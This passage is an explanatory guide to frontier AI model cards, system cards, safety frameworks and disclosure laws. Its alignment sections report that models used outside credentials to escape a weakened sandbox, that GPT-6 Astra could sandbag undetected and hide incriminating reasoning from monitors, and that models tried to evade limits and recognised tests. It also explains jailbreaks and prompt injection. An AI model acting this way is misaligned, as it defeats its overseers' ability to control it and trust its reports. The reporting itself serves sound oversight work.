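# Model cards and safety frameworks for frontier AI: what they disclose and how far it can be checked

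## What the documents are and who must publish them

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, publish documents about the safety of those models. Some documents describe what a single model is for, how the company tested it and what the tests found. Others set out the company's policy on which dangers it looks for in all its models and what it will do when it finds one. For most people outside the companies, these documents are the main evidence on whether a model is safe to use, and the companies write them about their own products. European law has required developers to publish some of this material or give it to an authority since August 2025, and Californian law has done so since January 2026.

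A *model card* is a document released with a model that states its intended uses, test results and known limits. A *system card* is longer and covers the model as customers use it, with its safeguards in place. It also includes tests for dangerous capabilities and the company's decision to release the model. A *safety framework* is a company's policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A *risk report* is a periodic document in which a company argues how large the risk from its models is, given its safeguards. Companies do not use these labels consistently. Google, for example, has put dangerous-capability results for its Gemini models in documents titled model cards, so a document's contents are a more reliable guide than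 its title.

### Six terms

An *evaluation* tests what a model can do or tends to do. Usually the testers give the model a set of tasks and score its answers. The score depends heavily on *elicitation*, the effort testers make to draw out the model's full ability through prompts, tools, further training and computing power. Careless testing can give a capable model a low score, and readers can't tell from the score alone whether the model is weak or was poorly tested.

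A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers risk, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, running classifiers that block harmful answers, monitoring users, or protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. A weak model with no safeguards and a strong model with good ones can carry the same residual risk, so a reader can learn little about danger from a list of capabilities alone.

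An *information hazard* is true information that could help someone do harm if it became public. The usual example is the questions and answers of a bioweapons test, since anyone could study from them. This is a good reason for a company to withhold details, but a company can also use it as an excuse, and outsiders often cannot tell the difference.

### How the documents fit together: Claude Opus 4

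Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. That version set a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which a model would cross if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The policy required Anthropic to test for this ability before release. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, with stronger protection of the weights and stronger barriers to misuse.

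The results are in the system card. In one evaluation, Anthropic asked people to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had the model to help, and a control group had only the internet. The plans of those with the model scored about two and a half times as high. Anthropic concluded from its tests that it could no longer rule out that the model had passed the threshold, and it released the model with the Level 3 safeguards as a precaution. In October 2025 the company added a pilot risk report on the danger that the model might take harmful actions of its own accord, and argued that this risk was very low but not negligible.

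The card reports a ratio of two and a half, but readers can't tell whether that is alarming without the framework, which sets out what Anthropic promised. The framework alone doesn't show whether that promise came into play. Even when the two are read together, the threshold contains the word "significantly" and no number, so the release decision rested on the company's judgement of the test results. Anthropic has since revised its policy, and a card makes sense only alongside the version of the framework that was in force when the company wrote the card.

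### The original model card

The model card began as a response to errors in face recognition. Researchers had found that commercial systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, but only after the systems were in use. The systems' documentation, if there was any, gave buyers almost no warning. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) pointed to the electronics industry, where a component comes with a datasheet on its performance under various test conditions. It proposed a record of one or two pages for every machine-learning model that a developer releases.

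Their template has nine parts:

- model details, such as the developer, date, version and licence
- intended use, including uses that are out of scope
- factors across which performance may vary: groups of people, instruments such as cameras, and environments such as poor lighting
- metrics, with the reasons for choosing them and the uncertainty in them
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses, which are the results themselves, broken down by each factor and by combinations of factors
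- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

The breakdown by combinations of groups was central to the proposal, because a system can perform well for women overall and for older people overall but still fail older women.

One of the two sample cards describes a classifier that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities, and whose errors a tester can count. Its false discovery rate is the share of its "smiling" verdicts that are wrong, FP / (FP + TP), where FP is the number of false positives and TP the number of true positives. Its false negative rate is the share of real smiles that it misses, FN / (FN + TP), where FN is the number of false negatives. Mitchell and colleagues reported a much higher false discovery rate for older men than for other groups, while men as a whole had a higher false negative rate. They gave 95 per cent confidence intervals. A buyer can act on their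 conclusion that the classifier suits tasks where catching a smile matters more than confirming the absence of one, such as picking out fun moments in a set of images.

The other sample card covers a classifier that scores comments for toxicity, and it compares two versions. The first performed badly on sentences with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later one did much better, which is a good reason to publish a new card with every release. The card gives little detail about the training data, just the word "proprietary" and a short description. Mitchell and colleagues allowed for this in the original template. They accepted that a developer may be unable to describe its training data in full, and in that case asked for basic details of how groups are distributed in it.

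Much of this carries over poorly to a general model. A smile detector has one task, and each picture has a right answer. A model like Claude or GPT takes almost any text and attempts whatever the user wants, from translation to writing software, so nobody can list all its uses or sort all its outputs into true and false positives. Its performance varies with the prompt and the tools around it, and its behaviour in customers' hands also depends on filters and monitoring outside the model. The most serious harms come from correct answers rather than mistakes, as when a model helps someone cultivate a pathogen, so an error rate does not measure them, however finely a card breaks it down.

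Mitchell and colleagues foresaw a weakness that the later documents share when they wrote that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of its creators. They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise cards enough to prevent them from misleading readers, deliberately or not. They wanted third-party audits and adversarial testing alongside the card.

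### System cards, frameworks and the Seoul commitments

OpenAI moved to the wider format in steps. In April 2022 it published an account of the risks and limits of DALL·E 2, an image generator. The document borrowed from the model card but also covered the filters and access rules around the model. In March 2023 OpenAI published the GPT-4 system card, which was about sixty pages long. It compared answers from an early version of the model with answers from the launched version to show what the safety work had changed.

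In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI described the dangers it had found and the steps it had taken, but it had not published beforehand what test result would make it hold the model back. Anthropic published the first safety framework to set such a threshold in advance in September 2023. OpenAI issued a trial version of its own in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Under all three, if testing shows that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further.

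A few days after Google DeepMind's publication, governments turned the practice into a common pledge. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen organisations that agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. The UK Government added more names in February 2025.

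Signatories commit to set thresholds at which severe risks "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to explain how they chose them, and to give specific examples of situations that would cross them. They may define a threshold by a model's capabilities, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use the model. They promise to develop and deploy a model further only if, by their own assessment, the residual risk would stay below the threshold, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy it at all. They also pledge public transparency, except where disclosure would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. In those cases they should still share the details with trusted actors such as their home governments. The commitments are voluntary, and the text contains no penalty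 for breaking them.

### What the law now requires

In the findings that open the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, legislators credit the major developers with making it an industry practice to publish frameworks voluntarily, but state that not all developers report consistently and sufficiently. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains almost the same finding. In the EU, the duties come from the AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which describes one way to meet the Act's duties on severe risk.

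| | State of California: SB 53 | New York State Senate: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; "large" ones also have revenue above $500 million a year | The same two tests, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models; the Code itself covers only those that sign it |
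| Published | Large developers: a framework. All: a transparency report at release, to which large developers add summaries of their risk assessments | The same | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Sent to an authority | Large developers: summaries of risk assessments on internal use, by default every three months | The same, plus a disclosure statement at least every two years | The framework, and a Safety and Security Model Report before the model goes on the market |
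| From | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | Under the AI Act, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three also require reports of serious incidents, on different deadlines. Reports go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, a new office within the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the European Commission's AI Office in the EU. The date for California comes from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

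American law uses different terms from the companies for mostly the same documents. A "frontier AI framework" in SB 53 is a safety framework. It must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, the security of its weights, and the risks from its own internal use of its models. A company can meet the "transparency report" requirement by including the required information in a system card or model card.

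The required information is limited. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less must publish its web address, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. This list includes no test results and is much shorter than the two pages Mitchell and colleagues proposed. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework.

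SB 53 also defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A system card with no results on bias, medical errors or effects on children would therefore satisfy SB 53 if it met the law's other requirements.

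Both state laws are limited in two more ways. First, they require a transparency report only when a company deploys a model, which they define as making it available to a third party. A company that uses a powerful new model only among its own staff therefore does not have to publish a report on it. The state receives summaries of any assessments of the risk from such use, but these are exempt from public-records requests. Second, the fines apply only to *large* frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing limit must still publish, but neither law's penalty clause covers it.

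New York copied most of California's text and tightened it in places. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. In California, a large developer can set its own reasonable schedule for the internal-use summaries by notifying the state, but in New York the office must agree to the schedule. The New York office can also write rules and consider further publication duties, so the state's requirements could grow without a new statute. The governor signed an amendment to the RAISE Act in March 2026, so older accounts of the act may be out of date. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that the amendment lowered the maximum fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million, and defined large developers by California's revenue test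 instead of by computing power.

In the EU, signing the Code is optional, and a provider may show by other means that it complies with the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act is binding, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model or order a recall. For models that were on the market before the rules began to apply, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The fullest document, the Model Report, goes to the AI Office. The law firm BCLP says it covers the identification, analysis and mitigation of systemic risks, so it falls between a system card and a risk report. Of the three jurisdictions, the EU has the strongest right to a company's evidence, but the public gets at most a summary.

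The fines differ much more than the duties do. Under the American laws, a company counts as large only if its annual revenue is over $500 million, so California's maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company it can apply to. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $300 million.

### What remains voluntary

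Companies still decide most of what these documents contain. California and New York require a framework that includes thresholds, but neither state sets how low a threshold must be, which evaluations a company must run or how much residual risk is too much. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* likewise says that the New York law relies on transparency and prescribes no technical safeguards. SB 53 "encourages" disclosures that match or exceed the industry's best practice but does not require them. Long system cards, detailed test results and public risk reports like Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 therefore go well beyond the legal minimum in the United States, and a company could shorten them at any time. Outside audits are also optional, even after California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *California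 Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

The two states require a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, and it can be fined if it doesn't. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The compliance rule gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because precise commitments are harder to meet and so carry more legal risk.

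These rules will change. Illinois has also enacted a law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the other two. By 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to revise SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. Among other things, the department must consider whether outsiders can verify which developers meet the definitions. In November 2026, California also published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

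### What a reader needs from these documents

A document of this kind, whatever its title and whichever law applies to it, is useful to an outsider only if it is complete, someone other than its author can check it, and its contents have consequences.

It is hard to judge whether a document is complete, because readers can't see which tests the company ran and left out. The state laws help a little by setting a minimum list of contents, but they require only summaries of risk assessments, which the company writes itself. The Seoul signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, but the text does not specify who should be able to do so. If a company publishes a score without the prompts, tools and settings behind it, it may be the only one able to make that assessment.

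A framework differs from a description in that crossing one of its thresholds changes what the company does next. SB 53 lets California's attorney general sue a large developer that breaks its own framework. The developer can still rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within thirty days.

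## Reading a system card

As of October 2026, Anthropic's newest full card covers Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, and OpenAI's covers GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September. Google's newest full card is harder to identify because the company publishes the full results of its dangerous-capability tests in separate framework reports. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on 13 October, but the company's frontier safety page lists only one framework report, for Gemini 3 Pro, a model from November 2025. After the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family", so Gemini 4 should get its own.

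The documents vary greatly in length. Anthropic's card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, is 244 pages long, according to *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026). OpenAI publishes the Astra card as a long web page without page numbers. Google describes its model cards as "simple, structured overviews".

Few people will read a 244-page system card in order, and it is more useful to follow one claim from the executive summary through the card. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* describes the path to look for, which runs from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and then to some account of the residual risk. If a step is missing, an outsider has only a summary of the company's judgement.

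Cards also change after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a change log. On 9 September OpenAI rewrote parts of the alignment section and removed a chart it thought was confusing. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. HealthBench scores copied from the card in its first nineteen days are therefore wrong, so a quotation from the card needs a date.

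### Training and data

The account of training is usually the thinnest part of a system card. OpenAI states that it trained Astra on diverse datasets, filtered them partly to reduce personal information, and used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason before it answers. It gives no quantities. Google promised somewhat more, introducing the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025) as having more essential information than its earlier cards, including on the training data and intended uses.

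The date on which the training data ends affects how to read the rest of a system card. If a test was public by then, the model may have seen the answers in training, and this contamination inflates the score. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96.7 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, against 69.3 for its predecessor. The exam opened on 21 March 2026, after the model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

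It also helps to know how a model relates to other models. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), Google built that model on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the older card is worth reading too. One card can also cover several products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one underlying model that the company sells in two forms, with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity on Fable. Test results for the underlying model alone apply to both products, but results for the safeguards may apply only to Fable.

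### Capability scores

Most capability scores are the percentage of tasks a model completed. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests complex tasks done through a computer's command line, Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 57.9, according to Anthropic figures reported in Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026). Other scores are ratings. Opus 5.5 has an Elo score of 1846 on GDPval-AA, which covers work tasks from 44 occupations. Elo ratings, which come from chess, are meaningful only when compared with another model's. On the usual scale, the higher-rated model is expected to win a share of comparisons equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the gap in points. That share is about 64 per cent for a gap of 100 points and about 53 per cent for a gap of 20.

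A company can describe the same improvement in several correct ways and publish whichever suits it. In a test on 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, rediscovered 89.6 per cent and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). That is a gain of 8.3 percentage points, a relative increase of 10.2 per cent, or a fall of about 44 per cent in the number of vulnerabilities missed.

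When a model scores at or near the maximum on a test, the test can't distinguish it from a much stronger model, and evaluators call the test *saturated*. For example, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model, reports 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

Buyers use these scores to choose a model, though Anthropic cautions that small score differences between frontier models no longer reliably match differences in real work. The scores also matter for safety, because companies often judge how dangerous a new model might be by checking whether it is much more capable than the last one.

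### Dangerous-capability tests

These tests are meant to show whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, or cause it alone. The raw results come in many units, such as the share of attacks completed, marks from expert graders, or hours of work saved. The company then converts them into a level defined in its safety framework.

A refusal would hide what a model can do, so Anthropic runs some tests on a "helpful-only" variant, a copy of the model with reduced safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that such a variant planned and ran a simulated covert influence campaign more effectively than Claude Opus 5 and slightly less effectively than Mythos 5.1. If a card doesn't make clear which variant was tested, a low score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability.

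OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, its first model to reach that level. OpenAI means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can discover new flaws in a wide range of strongly defended systems and turn them into working attacks, with no need for step-by-step human direction. Anthropic reports cyber tests on Opus 5.5 separately from the evaluations under its Responsible Scaling Policy. In its summary, Anthropic assigns them no level and says it sees no indication that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities. Readers can't conclude from "Critical" in one card and no level in the other that Astra is the more dangerous model, because the two companies classify their results differently.

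Google starts with the harm a model could cause. In the framework report for Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind says it looked for scenarios in which the model could give an attacker meaningful extra help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It then estimated the resulting harm using public literature, case studies, expert surveys and the judgement of its own staff. It calls the estimates "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data, and uses them to rank scenarios by the rough size of the harm. Anthropic's and OpenAI's summaries have no comparable estimates, though Google's are too uncertain to support a precise conclusion.

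Many threshold decisions rest on a comparison with an older model. Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 largely against Mythos 5.1, and two months earlier it had judged Claude Opus 5 against Fable 5 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). This is reasonable when the new model is no stronger, and it saves a lot of testing. But the evidence for a decision may then be in an earlier card, and any mistake there carries over. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepted the comparison for that model but complained that Opus 5 had saturated the tests of autonomous work, so the decision came down to the company's general impression.

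### Safeguard tests

A system card has to show that the safeguards are strong enough for the abilities the company has found. A reader first needs to know whether a test covers the model alone or the model with its surrounding safeguards. OpenAI ran its main safety and jailbreak tests on Astra without the classifiers and other protections that surround it in ChatGPT. (A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to get around a model's training to refuse.) The results therefore describe the model alone, and the full product should do better. Anthropic also tested how Opus 5.5 acts as an agent without its production safeguards. In those tests, the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious requests least often.

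The results are reported in several units. A *safe completion rate* is the share of conversations in which the model's answer and actions stay within the company's policy. OpenAI took the conversations for this test from difficult real-world cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rate is far higher than in ordinary traffic. For a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, OpenAI reports the share that the model refused, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

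That jailbreak test favors Astra over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was bound to do poorly because attacker models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges this in the card. It also took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data, which is a fairer test of whether Astra resists unfamiliar attacks.

Very high percentages take some arithmetic to interpret. *Prompt injection* is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page. On OpenAI's internal test of such attacks, the share that failed rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent, so the share that succeeded fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent. But an attacker can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 0.21 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be 88 per cent, since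 1 − 0.9979^1000 ≈ 0.88. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can ban a persistent attacker, so this is only a rough guide. OpenAI's test with adaptive jailbreakers directly accounts for repeated attempts, because Astra passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

Anthropic says it has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak" for Opus 5.5. Readers can't put a bound on the risk from this statement without knowing how many attempts were made and how skilled the attackers were. If n independent attempts all fail, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 3/n, which is 3 per cent after 100 attempts and 0.03 per cent after 10,000.

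Safeguards also have drawbacks, and a good card reports them. OpenAI tests Astra on harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. Anthropic accepted more false alarms from the cyber classifiers on Opus 5.5 to get a wider margin against jailbreaks.

### Alignment findings

*Alignment* here means whether a model does what its developer and users intend, including when it works alone for hours with access to files and accounts. It is usually measured as the share of scenarios or tasks in which the model did something it should not have. Anthropic measures it mainly with an automated audit of about 2,000 simulated scenarios. Mynavi News reports that Opus 5.5 tried to get past limits placed on it about 85 per cent less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, and that the attempts Anthropic found were of low severity and reported by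 the model itself.

Anthropic also ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to contain the model. Most of the tasks had no solution except escape. Help Net Security gives the share of scenarios in which each model used passwords or files from outside:

- Mythos 5: 39 per cent
- Mythos 5.1: 21 per cent
- Sonnet 5.5: 5.1 per cent
- Opus 5.5: 3.3 per cent
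- Mythos 5.2: 3.1 per cent

With about 1,800 scenarios, chance can move a result near 3 per cent by roughly 0.8 points either way. The large falls are real differences in this test, but the 0.2-point difference between the last two models could easily be due to chance.

OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These tasks are closer to real work than invented scenarios, but the result depends on the system that raises the flags.

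That system may miss some misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitors read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and the company found that Astra controls this text better than Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on an evaluation on purpose, which is known as *sandbagging*, the model could do so without detection. OpenAI stresses that these were adversarial tests in which it asked for the behaviour, and Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Still, if OpenAI cannot detect sandbagging, every low capability score in the card is weaker evidence that the model lacks that capability.

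Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 generated statements that they might be under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI added a similar caution to its Astra card six days after release, saying that the absence of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

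These findings inform how much freedom a company gives the model and how closely the company monitors it. OpenAI introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it widely, and it now monitors all use of Astra with tools, including by customers. The overall conclusion in Anthropic's cards is much less exact. In July the company described the alignment risk from Fable 5 as "very low", and in September it described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". It is hard to know how much changed because neither term comes with a probability.

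### External testing and the release decision

Cards usually summarise some tests by outsiders. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Frontier Design, another evaluator, tested Opus 5.5 before release. METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks to examine whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic (METR, 2026). METR drafted the summary in the card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, a security company, on prompt-injection tests of Astra. Google's documents for Gemini 3 mention external testing but don't name the testers. thezvi criticised this omission because nobody can ask an unnamed tester to confirm the account.

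A system card often states the release decision in only a sentence or two. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. OpenAI released Astra, despite its Critical rating, after strengthening protections against misuse and misalignment. OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards for a Critical model inside the company, and OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet them. A reader can start from the decision and look for the test result that supports each safeguard.

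| | Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Google DeepMind: Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 September 2026 | 3 September 2026, with later changes | November 2025 |
| Form and length | One PDF; the card for Opus 4.8 had 244 pages | Web page without page numbers | Short card and a separate framework report |
| Dangerous capabilities | Levels for chemical and biological weapons; a test of whether AI has doubled the pace of development | Levels such as Critical for cybersecurity | Capability levels, with rough estimates of harm behind them |
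| Named outside testers | METR, Frontier Design | Gray Swan, among others | None |
| Where the case for release appears | Executive summary, then the body of the card | Safety overview, then the body of the card | Summary in the card, full results in the report |

### Four kinds of statement

A paragraph in a system card can present a measured result, an inference from it, an opinion and a promise in the same confident tone, even though each needs a different check.

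A measured result, such as the finding on 54,000 coding tasks, has a test, a count and a unit. The useful questions are about how it was measured, for instance what counted as a flag and whether both models had the same tools.

An inference extends a result beyond the conditions of the test. OpenAI reports high refusal rates for Astra and adds that it believes they reflect its robustness training. That explanation is a plausible inference, but the measured rates alone don't prove it. Anthropic writes that external testing "produced findings consistent with" its view that Opus 5.5 had not crossed the threshold for AI research. METR states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold, so "consistent with" is accurate, but "confirmed" would be wrong.

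Some claims in a system card are opinions from staff or outside experts, and readers can easily mistake an opinion for a measurement when it includes a number. For example, graders may estimate that a task would take fifteen days without a model, without anyone having been timed doing it. Such estimates can be the best evidence available, and it helps to know what expertise the graders had, how closely they agreed and who paid them.

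A promise is a statement about what the company will do later. OpenAI "plans to share more information" about its monitoring but gives no date. Anthropic describes its wider margin against jailbreaks as temporary without saying when it will end. Some promises are written in the present tense, such as OpenAI's statement that it continues to monitor certain categories of harmful conversation after launch, which can only be an intention on the day of release.

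### Opus 5.5 and biological weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making existing weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel ones. The company treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

The CB-1 half is easy to justify. "Treating" a model as having an ability means assuming the worse case and applying the safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. If the model turns out to lack the ability, the company has blocked some customers unnecessarily.

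The CB-2 half is harder because the company concludes that the model falls short. Its evidence comes from a set of evaluations on which, according to the executive summary, Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1. In one of the more informative tests, people work with the model on a difficult scientific problem and submit a report for graders to score. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes results from the November card for Mythos 5.2, including a figure for Opus 5.5. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another rare earths.

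| Evidence | Result | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to reproduce the reports without the model | 8.4 working days for Opus 5.5; 15 for Mythos 5.2 | Graders' opinion |
| Feasibility of the reports | None above 3 out of 10, as of November | Graders' opinion |
| Participants who said the task was impossible in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2 | 13 of 16 with bacteriophages; 14 of 16 with rare earths | Participants' opinion |
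| Comparison of Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 across all tests | Only modest differences | Inference from the results |
| Weaknesses that had counted against CB-2 for Mythos 5.1 | No improvement on several of them | Staff judgement, based on tests |
| Safeguards on Opus 5.5 | The same expanded biological safeguards as on Fable 5 and 5.1 | Action, with an implied promise to maintain it |

If the limit of 16 hours, or two working days, also applied to Opus 5.5, the graders' estimate implies that people with the model worked about four times as fast as they would have without it. The figure for Mythos 5.2 implies about seven and a half times as fast. Both ratios rely on the graders' estimates of how long the work would have taken without the model, whereas the ratio of two and a half from Claude Opus 4's trial came from comparing two groups who actually did the task.

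Anthropic gives more weight to the model's failures than to these speed-ups. In the passages thezvi quotes, Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2, like previous models, cites literature that is only superficially relevant and overrates the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Someone designing a new weapon would need to judge both relevance and novelty well. Anthropic argues that Opus 5.5's failures limit how far it can replace scarce human experts, and that it therefore has not reached CB-2.

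Calling a weakness "disqualifying" is a judgement. Testers can count how often a model cites an irrelevant paper, but no test in the summary establishes how often it must do so before it is useless to a weapons programme, or whether a skilled team could correct the errors. Anthropic decided that certain weaknesses ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1, and then found that several of them remained in Opus 5.5. The finding about Opus 5.5 depends on testing, but it applies the standard that staff chose for Mythos 5.1.

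The graders' estimate rose by almost 80 per cent between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic still did not place the newer model at CB-2. Thezvi agrees with that decision and thinks such a modest overall improvement is unlikely to have pushed the model past the threshold. But he objects that Anthropic has not made clear what higher number would have triggered it, and he doubts that the method will catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. The low feasibility scores support Anthropic's conclusion for now, but to know what result would overturn it, a reader would need a cutoff that the company set before the test.

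## Reading a safety framework: how risk is assessed

A cutoff that a company sets before testing a model belongs in its safety framework. The main frameworks follow much the same procedure. The company chooses which dangers to track, works out how each could lead to harm, sets thresholds and tests its models against them. If a model crosses a threshold, the company adds safeguards, judges the remaining risk and decides whether to go ahead. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers all these steps. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, appears to be the current text, although OpenAI announced a revision in August 2026.

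### Choosing the dangers

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability must meet five criteria to get on this list:

- there is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm
- OpenAI can measure the capability
- the harm would be severe, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
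- nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021
- the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy

Persuasion was on the list until 2025, when OpenAI decided it did not fit the criteria and moved it to its usage rules. The strangest of the five criteria is that OpenAI must be able to measure the capability, since being hard to measure does not make a danger smaller. OpenAI puts such dangers on a second list, called "Research Categories", which it promises to study. They include nuclear and radiological weapons, self-replication and sandbagging.

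Some entries on the second list still have consequences. If a model sandbags, OpenAI says it will either find a test that overcomes the problem or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's true score. Since GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected in OpenAI's tests, anyone relying on a low score in its card should look for that upper bound.

OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 in response to the Californian and European rules. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) called the older framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer one adds harmful manipulation and loss of control, and adopts SB 53's measure of severity, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The dollar figure is less than a hundredth of the one in the older framework. Although OpenAI has widened its definition of severe harm, the top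 two tiers for cybersecurity and biology repeat the older capability thresholds almost word for word.

### From a danger to a threshold

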